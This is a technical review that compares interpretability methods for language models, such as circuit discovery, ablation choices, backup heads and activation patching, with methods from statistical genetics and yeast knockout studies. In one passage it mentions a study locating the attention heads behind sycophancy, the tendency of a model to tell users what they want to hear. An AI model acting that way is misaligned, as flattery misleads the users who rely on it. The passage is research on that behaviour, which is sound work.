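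The kind of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The correct circuit includes this edge if ablation sets activations to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablation substitutes activations from another input, which leaves the information unchanged. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on such networks, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as the algorithms.

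Two analysts who use different ablations may find different circuits because the ablations measure different things. Differences between their circuits can therefore come from the choice of ablation as well as from errors in the search.

### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

Mahale varied all these choices together for the name completion task in GPT-2 small, using a software library that Miller and colleagues had released. The design combined six methods of scoring edges, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt (for the ablations that use one), four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. This gave 15,840 specifications, each an analysis that a competent researcher could defend. A seventh scoring method was excluded because it crashed every time. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered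 the plan before the main run.

A fixed program then converted each circuit into a statement like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement names the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, which left 7,561 statements. Just over half of these came from specifications that used comprehensiveness, a metric of how much performance falls when the circuit is removed. Nearly all specifications with that metric produced a circuit, compared with only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone.

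| pairs of specifications | statements that differ |
|---|---|
| **all pairs** | 73.2% |
| **same sample of prompts** | 73.1% |
| **same ablation** | 70.1% |
| **same metric** | 59.4% |
| **same circuit size** | 27.5% |
| **same circuit size, comparing only the layers** | 27.1% |

Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is consistent with the bootstrap results, because a new sample can replace a quarter of a circuit's edges and still leave most of the circuit in the same layers.

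Circuit size matters far more. The most common statement (41% of the total) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory. But by the study's counts, at least two thirds of the circuits behind the first statement had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the network's edges. Such a circuit could contain a small late-layer circuit, so both statements may accurately describe nested circuits.

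Circuit size also distorts the comparison of edges. Mahale reports a median Jaccard overlap of 0.04 and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. But a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.001. The published counts imply that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. The overlap in those pairs could not exceed 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

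The 27% is therefore the fairer estimate of how often two analysts would disagree about where a behaviour takes place, but the rate varied widely with circuit size. Between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed about the statement for sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, and none did for circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges.

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. With size held fixed, 42% of their statements differed, compared with 27% for the discovered circuits, so discovery gives more consistent statements than random selection overall. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, because a random selection that large involves nearly every component and almost always leads to the same statement.

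The study has one author and covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Circuits that differ in their edges but not in their behaviour

In their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed only the input. Each sequence contained five random words, a sixth word as the target, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the sixth word. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition. The repeated samples show how much circuits differ when the frequency band stays the same.

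| model | overlap, same band | overlap, different bands | accuracy on own band | accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-70m** | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| **Pythia-160m** | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| **Pythia-410m** | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| **Pythia-1b** | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| **Pythia-1.4b** | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37, and two from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search. The accuracy columns show that circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own.

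In Pythia-1.4b, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than in the other direction. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. The circuits for rare words were larger, which probably explains the difference. This pattern did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits again differed in their edges and transferred well.

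Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the transfer test as adding "band-specific" edges to the edges that all five conditions share. The reported gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between this shared core and the complete circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything outside the core, much of which other bands' circuits also contain. The test shows that whole circuits transfer, but it provides less evidence about edges found in only one band.

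Those edges do appear to be borderline cases. When edges were ranked by EAP-IG, which was not used to select them, 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one band fell outside a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges common to all bands. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and if several routes through the network work equally well, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one remains.

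Geneticists have a similar problem when two neighbouring SNPs tag the same cause. One study may report the first SNP and another the second, although both found the same signal. The comparison with circuit edges is only an inference. The SNPs can replace each other because of linkage disequilibrium, but the edges can do so only if the network can perform the task without some of them.

In another experiment, which did not depend on the discovered circuits, the team took the activation at the final position from a sequence in one frequency band and put it into the run for a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. This is stronger evidence of a common representation than the transfer of circuits, although it concerns only one stage of the computation.

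### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

Researchers who find no difference in function need to show that they could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated whether the network should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged the memorised answers but not copying. Before extracting any circuits, the team had therefore established that the two rules depended on different components.

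| | same rule | different rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Jaccard overlap** | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| **accuracy of a transferred circuit** | almost 100% | 58% |

The scoring compared the answers that the two rules would give, so 58% is not far above guessing. So transfer can reveal separate mechanisms when they exist. But this control is easier than a real case, because these networks have only four layers and the two rules rely on different types of component. In a large pretrained model, two mechanisms might share most of their parts.

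The study also found a flaw in *source-level* evaluation, a common way of testing circuits. This method keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so it lets through a lot of information that the circuit is supposed to exclude. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges and ablates all others. In Pythia-1.4b, the core common to all five conditions scored about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70m. A researcher using source-level evaluation could therefore mistake an incomplete circuit for a nearly perfect one.

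The main limitations are the small number of repeated samples, the reliance on one model family, and the simplicity of both tasks. ACDC also makes a single decision about each edge for all word positions, so the transfer test would not detect when two circuits use the same edge at different positions.

### The disagreement over function

Mahale concludes that unstable circuits are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable. This conclusion rejects the charitable reading that these results suggest, in which the search draws from a large set of equivalent circuits. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015.

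Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly, their chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they never fail on the same prompt, they agree on 90 prompts, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095 = −0.05. Two good circuits that agree on nine prompts in ten can therefore have a kappa near zero, because they don't make the same mistakes.

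Bayat Makou and colleagues found low kappas too, and interpreted them in the opposite way.

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues, four larger models |
|---|---|---|
| **what varied** | method, ablation, metric, size and prompts | word frequency and prompts |
| **circuit accuracy** | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 80% to 97% |
| **same verdict on a prompt** | 60% | 78% to 93% |
| **kappa** | 0.015 | near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands |

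They took the low values to mean that errors vary from one extraction to the next and are unrelated to word frequency. This interpretation is reasonable for circuits that are nearly always right and also transfer well.

Many of Mahale's circuits make frequent errors. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits answered about 51% of prompts correctly. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, guessing would score 50%. We cannot learn whether circuits that perform the task are equivalent by comparing circuits that barely perform it. The larger circuits reached 95% accuracy, and their kappas were also below 0.05, but at that accuracy kappa depends on a handful of errors.

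The low kappas could also have a simpler cause. If Mahale scored each circuit on the prompts selected by its own random seed and prompt variant, only about one pair of circuits in ten would share the same prompts. The verdicts in all other pairs would be unrelated, regardless of how the circuits behaved. A true kappa between 0.15 and 0.27 in the pairs with the same prompts would then produce an overall kappa between 0.015 and 0.027.

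The same mismatch could explain the odd Pythia result that circuits from different bands agreed more than circuits from the same band. Two circuits from the same band always come from different samples, each with its own test sequences. It is uncertain whether either calculation mixed prompts in this way, but the researchers could check without rerunning any model.

Low overlap is also inconclusive, because two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied the same model and task as Mahale, and searched for different circuits by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. They found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289 that shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt when all edges outside it were set to zero.

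However, an optimiser can assemble working circuits that the intact network does not use. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges, 93% of the second circuit's edges remained, yet the network's accuracy fell to 46%. The second circuit works alone, but it did not maintain the network's accuracy when only the first circuit was removed. The experiment shows that nearly disjoint circuits can give the same answers, but GPT-2 small may not normally complete names in two separate ways.

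Current evidence that circuits are interchangeable is stronger for changes of input than for changes of method. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested transfer directly and included a control in which it failed. Mahale's kappa is too ambiguous to refute their findings, but their experiments cannot show that circuits found with different ablations are equivalent. In either case, a single search is poor evidence that a behaviour takes place in the late layers, because another valid circuit may lie mostly elsewhere.

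To test whether Mahale's circuits are interchangeable, a researcher could keep those that closely match the full model and run them on the same prompts. Comparing logit differences would use the information in every prompt instead of only the errors. The researcher could then test each circuit with the settings used to find the others. Interchangeable circuits should perform about as well with those settings as with their own. It would be best to vary the edge-scoring method first, since a new ablation may change what the circuit has to do.

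Even successful transfer would not establish whether the network has several independent routes to the answer or one mechanism for which a search can find several different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both possibilities, and that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence of independent routes.

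## Experiments that intervene: gene knockouts and activation patching

Human geneticists can study only the combinations of variants that people happen to carry, while interpretability researchers can change any activation in a network, hold everything else fixed and run the same input again. One could object that this difference undermines the comparison between the two fields, since linkage disequilibrium, unmeasured variants and rare combinations are problems of observation, and researchers who can change part of a network and see what happens don't need to guess its role from correlations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes research on networks as almost the opposite of most causal research, because the researcher knows the causal model down to every parameter, can run long chains of interventions quickly and can read all the variables at once.

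The objection holds for human populations, but yeast geneticists can intervene too, by deleting two genes and measuring what happens. Their work shows which problems disappear when experiments replace observation. Interventions on networks have their own difficulties, because a network can respond to damage in ways that hide what the damaged part was doing.

### Deleting genes two at a time

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most of the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast in pairs. They used automated equipment to cross strains that each had one mutated gene, then measured the size of the double mutants' colonies. For most genes, the mutation was a deletion. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so for those genes they used mutant versions that still partly work at the temperature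 of the experiment.

They scored each pair with the formula

f(AB) = f(A) × f(B) + ε,

where f is growth relative to normal yeast and ε is the interaction. If one mutant grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and another at 0.7, the double mutant should grow at 0.56. If it grows at only 0.40, ε is −0.16 and the interaction is negative. This null is multiplicative, which is a choice of scale, since an additive null would predict 0.50.

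The team built about 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, or roughly 4% of the combinations tested. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes. The team classified around 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes as synthetic lethal because their interactions were so strongly negative. In these pairs, the cell survives either deletion but not both. By comparison, the search of British biobank data described earlier found 38 pairwise interactions between common human variants.

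Costanzo and colleagues could intervene on genes, but they still needed statistics to limit false positives. If no genes interacted, 23 million tests at P < 0.05 would still give about 1.15 million false positives, more than the number of interactions they reported. They also required ε to be above 0.08 or below −0.08, and offered a stricter cutoff for users who wanted fewer false positives. To estimate how reliable a single screen was, they repeated the screens for 40 mutants at least five times. They also discarded 319 strains whose results looked too much like those of other strains screened in the same batch. Deleting a gene breaks its correlation with neighbouring variants, but it doesn't correct errors that affect every colony measured in the same week.

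The negative interactions often pointed to shared functions. Pairs of essential genes whose proteins physically bind each other had a negative interaction half the time, about ten times the usual rate. In the map, the interactions of one uncharacterised essential gene also resembled those of genes that process the ends of RNA molecules, which suggested that it had a similar role. Costanzo and colleagues tested this directly and found that mutants of the gene, now called *IPA1*, process RNA badly.

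Positive interactions between essential genes were as reproducible as the negative ones, but the team found no significant overlap with physical binding or any other known relationship between the genes. Cordell's warning about inferring mechanisms from statistical interactions therefore applies even when researchers have made both changes themselves and repeated the experiment.

### Common in cells, small in populations

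Deletions show what happens when genes stop working, but most natural variants are milder. Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) crossed a laboratory strain of yeast with a vineyard strain to find out how much interactions contribute to natural differences (*Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*). Wherever the parents' DNA differs, an offspring inherits one parent's letter or the other's with about equal probability. The cross works like random masking in a network, because the experimenter doesn't choose each variant but knows that their combinations are close to random.

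The study measured 20 growth traits in 4,390 yeast offspring. In the median trait, additive effects explained 43% of the variation and pairwise interactions explained 9%. The 9% may be too high for yeast traits in general, because the researchers favoured traits for which earlier data left more room for interactions. The largest additive effect of a single position explained 26% of the variation in a trait, while the largest interaction explained 3.3%.

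The search of all pairs found 205 interactions at a false discovery rate of 10%. In 189 of them, at least one position also had a significant main effect. In the other 16, neither did. Because the variants had a frequency of 50%, the XOR interactions that screening on main effects misses would have been among those 16, and their small number is reassuring for methods that screen this way.

*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports a consistent result from a newer experiment that crossed more than two parent strains. It tested the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes in ten growth conditions. Of these 1,200 interactions, 57% were significant, but they explained a median of only 1.5% of the variation beyond the additive model. This figure is probably inflated, because it comes from the strongest signals and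 is barely above the experiment's detection limit of about 1.4%.

Interactions can be common inside cells and still explain little of the variation in a population, partly because an additive model absorbs much of their effect. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, calculated how much. In one of their models, a trait is high when a person's letters at two places in the genome match and low when they do not, with intermediate values for people who carry one copy of each letter. The effect of either variant therefore reverses depending on the other. If H₁ and H₂ are the shares of people with one copy of each letter at the two places, the variances are

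additive variance = a²(H₁ + H₂ − 4H₁H₂)

interaction variance = a²H₁H₂,

where a sets the size of the effect. With a = 1 and the same frequency at both places, the results are as follows.

| frequency of each variant | additive variance | interaction variance | additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |
| **30%** | 0.134 | 0.176 | 43% |
| **10%** | 0.230 | 0.032 | 88% |
| **1%** | 0.038 | 0.0004 | 99% |

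The biology is the same in every row. When the second variant is rare, nearly everyone has the same DNA letters at that position, so the first variant has the same effect in nearly everyone. The additive model then predicts well, even though the first variant's effect reverses in the few people with the other letters.

This holds even though the simulated trait from the first section had a lower additive share when both variants were rare, because two rare variants that matter only in combination also produce very little variation. If the trait equals the number of copies of one variant times the number of copies of the other, its variance is 0.011 when both have a frequency of 5%. At 95%, the variance is 0.69, and 99% of it is additive. Hill and colleagues found in many models that the additive share tends to be low at frequencies where there is little genetic variance of any kind, so those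 cases hardly affect the total.

Twin studies fit this account. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that additive effects would produce. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the same ratio would appear if genes rarely interacted, and that comparisons between maize populations could not settle the question. The yeast cross is informative here because its variants have a frequency of about 50%, where interactions are most likely to appear as interaction variance. Interactions still explained much less of the variance than additive effects did.

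*Open problems in human trait genetics* therefore warns against assuming the additive model just because it is convenient and popular. A model can predict traits across a population well and still be wrong about what happens inside a cell.

### Effects that appear only after a second removal

McGrath and colleagues found something similar to synthetic lethality in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and also by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer ought to disrupt later layers as well.

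The later layers were compensating. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so replacing the output of a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing the effect.

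The best-studied case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing its three main name-copying heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant head. In that case, even a researcher who can measure every component cannot tell the two apart without removing the component that the backup replaces.

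The paper's own method measures each head's effect in the intact network and again after removing the three main heads, then ranks heads by how much their effect grows. This growth equals the sum of all the interactions between a head and the removed set, including those that involve more than two heads. The method resembles the biobank tests that measure how one variant interacts with many others at once, and has the same limitation, because the sum does not show which removed heads matter.

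In this ranking, a documented backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. To check whether any serious damage would give the same result, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. When they removed one of those sets instead, a backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. This control is much stronger than the random set of heads discussed earlier.

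However, the researchers knew beforehand which three heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and nobody studying a new task would know which of them has backups.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the label "backup" covers more than one behaviour. After they ablated the main heads, the contribution of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three other heads from the published list of backups contributed almost exactly as much as before. These three resemble the main heads in other ways and may do the same work alongside them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* set them to zero, so the two studies' results for a particular head are not directly comparable.

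The comparison with yeast also shows that the sign of an interaction reveals little about its cause. *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks* reports that pairs of genes with synthetic lethal or similar interactions may act in parallel pathways that compensate for each other, or in the same essential process. Backup heads resemble the parallel pathways. But 63% of the yeast gene pairs that belong to the same essential protein complex also had negative interactions, probably because a cell cannot tolerate two partial failures in such a complex. Likewise, if knocking out two heads in a neural network does more damage than expected, it could mean that they back each other up or that they both support a step the network cannot do without. This is an inference from yeast that nobody seems to have tested systematically.

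Backups also show that an interaction can be large in an experiment and contribute nothing to the variation that people normally see, as in the table of allele frequencies. Suppose a main head adds 5 to the logit difference on every prompt, and a backup adds 5 only if the main head is missing. The logit difference is 5 with both heads, 5 with either one alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5. But on ordinary prompts the main head is always there, so the backup never affects an answer.

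McGrath and colleagues find it puzzling that training produces such backups, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

### How far pairs and groups depart from additivity

Several 2026 studies removed components separately and together. Their results vary widely, partly because they removed different components and measured the damage in different ways.

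*Mechanistic Tomography (2026)* removed groups of heads from the name-completion circuit by mean ablation. Removing the main heads lowered the logit difference by 0.304, while removing the negative heads, which push against the right name, raised it by 2.270. These effects add up to a rise of 1.966, but removing both groups together raised the logit difference by only 0.136, which is 1.830 less. The rise was smaller because, without the main heads, the negative heads have much less evidence for the right name to suppress.

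Even with an interaction that large, an additive model, which gave each head a fixed separate effect, explained 76% of the variation in the results. As in the yeast cross, additive effects accounted for most of the variation even though some parts clearly interacted. The 76% depends on which combinations of heads the researchers chose to remove as well as on the network, just as the yeast figures depend on allele frequencies.

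*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation (2026)* studied pairs of one attention head and one MLP block in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The interaction ranged from 7% to 33% of the summed sizes of the two separate effects. These figures come from only three test cases, so they show that such interactions exist but not how common they are.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer (2026)* studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In each of several models, the researchers picked the five clearest induction heads and a larger community of heads to which such heads belong. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads had an effect of less than 5%, because other heads compensated. In four other models, ablating the five heads alone did matter, but the separate effects of ablating them and ablating the rest of the community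 added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community at once.

The same study shows that a fair control can be hard to find. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in each of 17 layers. A control group with the same number of heads in each layer therefore had to share 222 heads with the community, and ablating it had an effect of 90.5%. Ablating a control group of the same size drawn only from the remaining heads had an effect of 2.9%, compared with 97.1% for the community. But this second group was distributed differently across layers, so neither comparison is completely fair.

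Some reported interactions may come from the scale used to measure effects. *Gotta Catch them all (2026)* looked for attention heads behind sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. For one type of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together did 0.96 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each one separately. For two other types, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48, which the paper interprets as a sign that the heads depend on one another.

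The study scores individual heads by KL divergence. If it scored the groups the same way, ratios above 1 are weak evidence of interaction, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits when the change is small. Suppose two heads each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and removing either one gives a divergence of 0.01. Removing both doubles the shift and gives a divergence of 0.04, twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the heads are additive in logits. Ten such heads would give a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1.27 could therefore mean only that some of the heads shift the output in similar directions.

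The choice of prompts also affects how much interaction an experiment finds. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, two measurements that differ only by an interaction. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When it used three different names, so that no name was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. They prove that the interaction is limited by how far the two prompts move the head's output, how far they move the rest of the network, and how curved the later computation is between them. A researcher who uses nearly identical prompts may therefore find little interaction and conclude too quickly that the network is additive.

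Researchers often test circuit discovery methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, and the same result limits what these tests can show. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found almost no interactions in 99 of them. A compiled network usually stores each variable in its own set of directions, so changing one variable seldom alters the effect of another. A method could recover these circuits perfectly and still fail on a trained network with many backup components.

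### Activations that the network would not produce

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no prompt would cause. Zero and mean ablation can do this, and so can patching in an activation from another prompt, which is realistic by itself but may not fit the other activations in the current run. Such replacements are also noisy. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 of them for each prompt because they found large differences between them.

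Researchers sometimes replace only an activation's component along one direction, which they think represents a concept, rather than the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this more targeted intervention can change the output as expected even if the network does not use that direction to represent the concept. The patch can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally does not.

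A small invented network shows how this is possible. Its activation has three parts, and its output is u + 2q.

| | u (used) | d (ignored) | q (dormant) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **prompt 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **prompt 2** | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **prompt 1, patched along d + q** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The network computes its answer from u and ignores d. On every prompt, d equals u and q is zero. Suppose a researcher patches prompt 1 along the direction in which d and q change equally, using the value from prompt 2. The sum of d and q is 1 on prompt 1 and −1 on prompt 2, so the patch subtracts 1 from each. The output changes from 1 to −1, which is the answer for prompt 2. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the information, even though the patch did not change u.

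This network is purely additive, so d and q do not interact, but the patch might also look like evidence that they do, since patching either one alone changes nothing. Patching both completely changes nothing either, because d has no effect and q is zero on both prompts. Only the mixed direction has an effect, because it converts a difference in d into a value of q that no prompt produces. In this example, comparing the patch along that direction with a complete patch of both parts would expose the error. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful patch needs further evidence before anyone can say what the direction represents, though they do not reject patching along chosen directions.

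These difficulties also affect attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another to produce a particular output. The natural check is to suppress one feature and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. A change in the predicted direction supports the graph. If the predicted change doesn't appear, the connection may not exist, or a backup may have replaced it. Suppressing a feature very strongly can also produce an activation outside the network's normal range. A graph could pass every single-feature test and still be wrong about what happens when two features are absent, so claims about joint effects require suppressing features together as well as separately.

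### Which problems intervention solves

The objection from full access is correct about the problems caused by correlation, including phantom interactions. Rare combinations are not an obstacle either, because an experimenter can create any combination, as the yeast team did 23 million times. For networks, both advantages depend on changing the component that the claim is about, which the patch along d + q did not do.

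Noise and multiple testing become easier to deal with but do not disappear. Yeast researchers needed replicates and a minimum effect size even though they had made every mutation themselves, and neural network researchers still have to check their findings on new prompts.

Researchers who intervene must still choose the scale, the replacement values and the background against which to measure an effect. Inferring a mechanism from an interaction also remains as uncertain as before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that redundancy makes this inference especially hard in networks, and that the remedy is more targeted interventions. Researchers followed this course with *IPA1*, using its interactions to form a hypothesis about the gene's function and a different kind of experiment to confirm it.

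Yeast researchers know where a gene begins and ends, so they know what they have deleted. People who study neural networks can change any number in a network, but this access doesn't show them which numbers belong together. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because it was unclear how to group neurons into meaningful units, and they acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse.

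## Which safeguards from genetics work for neural networks

Geneticists have safeguards against most of the errors described so far, often because they made those errors in published work first. Interpretability researchers can copy some of these almost unchanged. Others depend on assumptions that hold for genomes or tables of clinical data, but not for the features inside a language model.

### Stating the scale and the additive null

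An interaction is a departure from an additive prediction, so researchers should write down the outcome, its scale and that prediction before they start looking for interactions. A test that assumes effects add up on the wrong scale can produce false findings. In genetics simulations discussed in *How to increase our belief in discovered statistical interactions*, logistic regression, which assumes that effects add up in log-odds, gave the most false positives when the effects of two variants added up in probability or in odds.

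The same review describes a way to avoid relying on one scale. The analyst tests a pair on several scales and keeps the largest P value, so the pair passes only if it departs from additivity on all of them. The two words in the film-review example would fail, because they add exactly in logits. The choice of scales still matters, because the analyst discards a pair that is additive on any one of them. With a long list of scales, the analyst would discard nearly every interaction that some rescaling can remove.

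The safeguard of stating the scale on which an interaction is measured works for neural networks without further assumptions and takes almost no effort. A claim about two components should also say what replaced them during ablation, because the replacement values set the reference point. The argument for this safeguard is algebraic, and no study seems to have counted how many false claims it would prevent in interpretability.

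### Fitting the additive effects first

Hemani and colleagues recommend that tests for epistasis routinely adjust for additive effects located by fine-mapping, which narrows an association down to the variant most likely to cause it. This kind of adjustment removed 74 of the 131 replicated interactions in the study of female twins.

They also describe two ways the adjustment can fail. First, researchers often impute a variant, or infer it from neighbouring variants, which introduces errors. If the variant explains 70% of the variation in a gene's expression and the imputed version has an r² of 0.9 with the real one, the adjustment leaves behind 7% of the variation, which is still a large additive effect. Second, the variant's effect may differ from person to person, so subtracting its average effect leaves some of it in the data, even if sequencing recorded the variant perfectly.

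A researcher who regresses a model's output on learned features can make the same adjustment. Before adding product terms, the regression should include the other features that affect the output and allow each main effect to be nonlinear. It should also account for the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce, for example by adding a column for that part's direct contribution to the logit difference. Both failures that Hemani and colleagues describe are likely here too. A learned feature may only roughly match the network's own direction, and its effect probably varies from prompt to prompt, as the effects of single edges do. Intervening to set the features' values avoids most of these difficulties, so the adjustment matters mainly for studies that cannot intervene.

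Another check is to compare the result with shuffled data that keep the main effects. For disease studies, the review describes shuffling each variant's genotypes separately within the patients and within the healthy controls. This preserves how common each variant is in each group, and therefore its main effect, but removes any joint pattern. It also removes linkage disequilibrium, so two variants that are merely correlated can appear to interact. The shuffle also fixes the scale as log-odds, because variants that are independent within both groups have additive effects on the log-odds. Learned features often occur together, so the shuffled residuals described earlier are a better null for networks.

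### How knockoffs work

Controlling the false discovery rate usually requires a P value for every test, and researchers have no reliable way to calculate P values for interactions inside a neural network. Knockoffs remove the need for P values. A knockoff is a dummy copy of a feature that correlates with the other features just as the original does, but adds no information about the outcome.

1. The analyst generates a knockoff for every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged.
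2. The analyst fits one model to the original features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, the analyst calculates W, the importance of the original minus the importance of its knockoff. If a feature is irrelevant, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. The analyst picks the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no higher than the target rate, and reports the features with W ≥ t.

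Comparing an irrelevant SNP with a shuffled copy of itself could make the SNP look relevant. If the SNP is next to a causal one, it predicts the trait through linkage disequilibrium, while its shuffled copy predicts nothing. A knockoff avoids this problem because it has the same correlation with the causal SNP as the original does. The method assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the features well enough to imitate it. This is reasonable for genotypes because geneticists have large databases of them.

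### From single features to pairs

Knockoffs were designed for single features, and *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) identified a problem with extending them to interactions in neural networks. The usual interaction scores are high for any two features that both matter, even if their effects only add up. Knockoffs have no main effects, so pairs that contain them get low scores, which makes the estimated error rate lower than the true one. DeepROCK therefore divides each interaction score by the square root of the product of the two main-effect scores. For example, a pair with a raw score of 6 and main-effect scores of 9 and 4 gets a final score of 1, as does a pair with a raw score of 0.5 and main-effect scores of 1 and 0.25. The division could inflate noise when both main effects are close to zero.

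Diamond, a later method by Chen and colleagues, replaces the division with a regression. It works with many kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees. Diamond trains the model on the original features and their knockoffs together, then scores every pair except a feature with its own knockoff. With 30 features, this gives 435 original pairs and 1,305 pairs that contain at least one knockoff. The regression predicts each pair's score from the two main-effect scores and from any tendency of either feature to score high regardless of the outcome, and only the remainder counts as interaction.

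To estimate the error rate above a given threshold, Diamond calculates

(pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs of two knockoffs) / original pairs.

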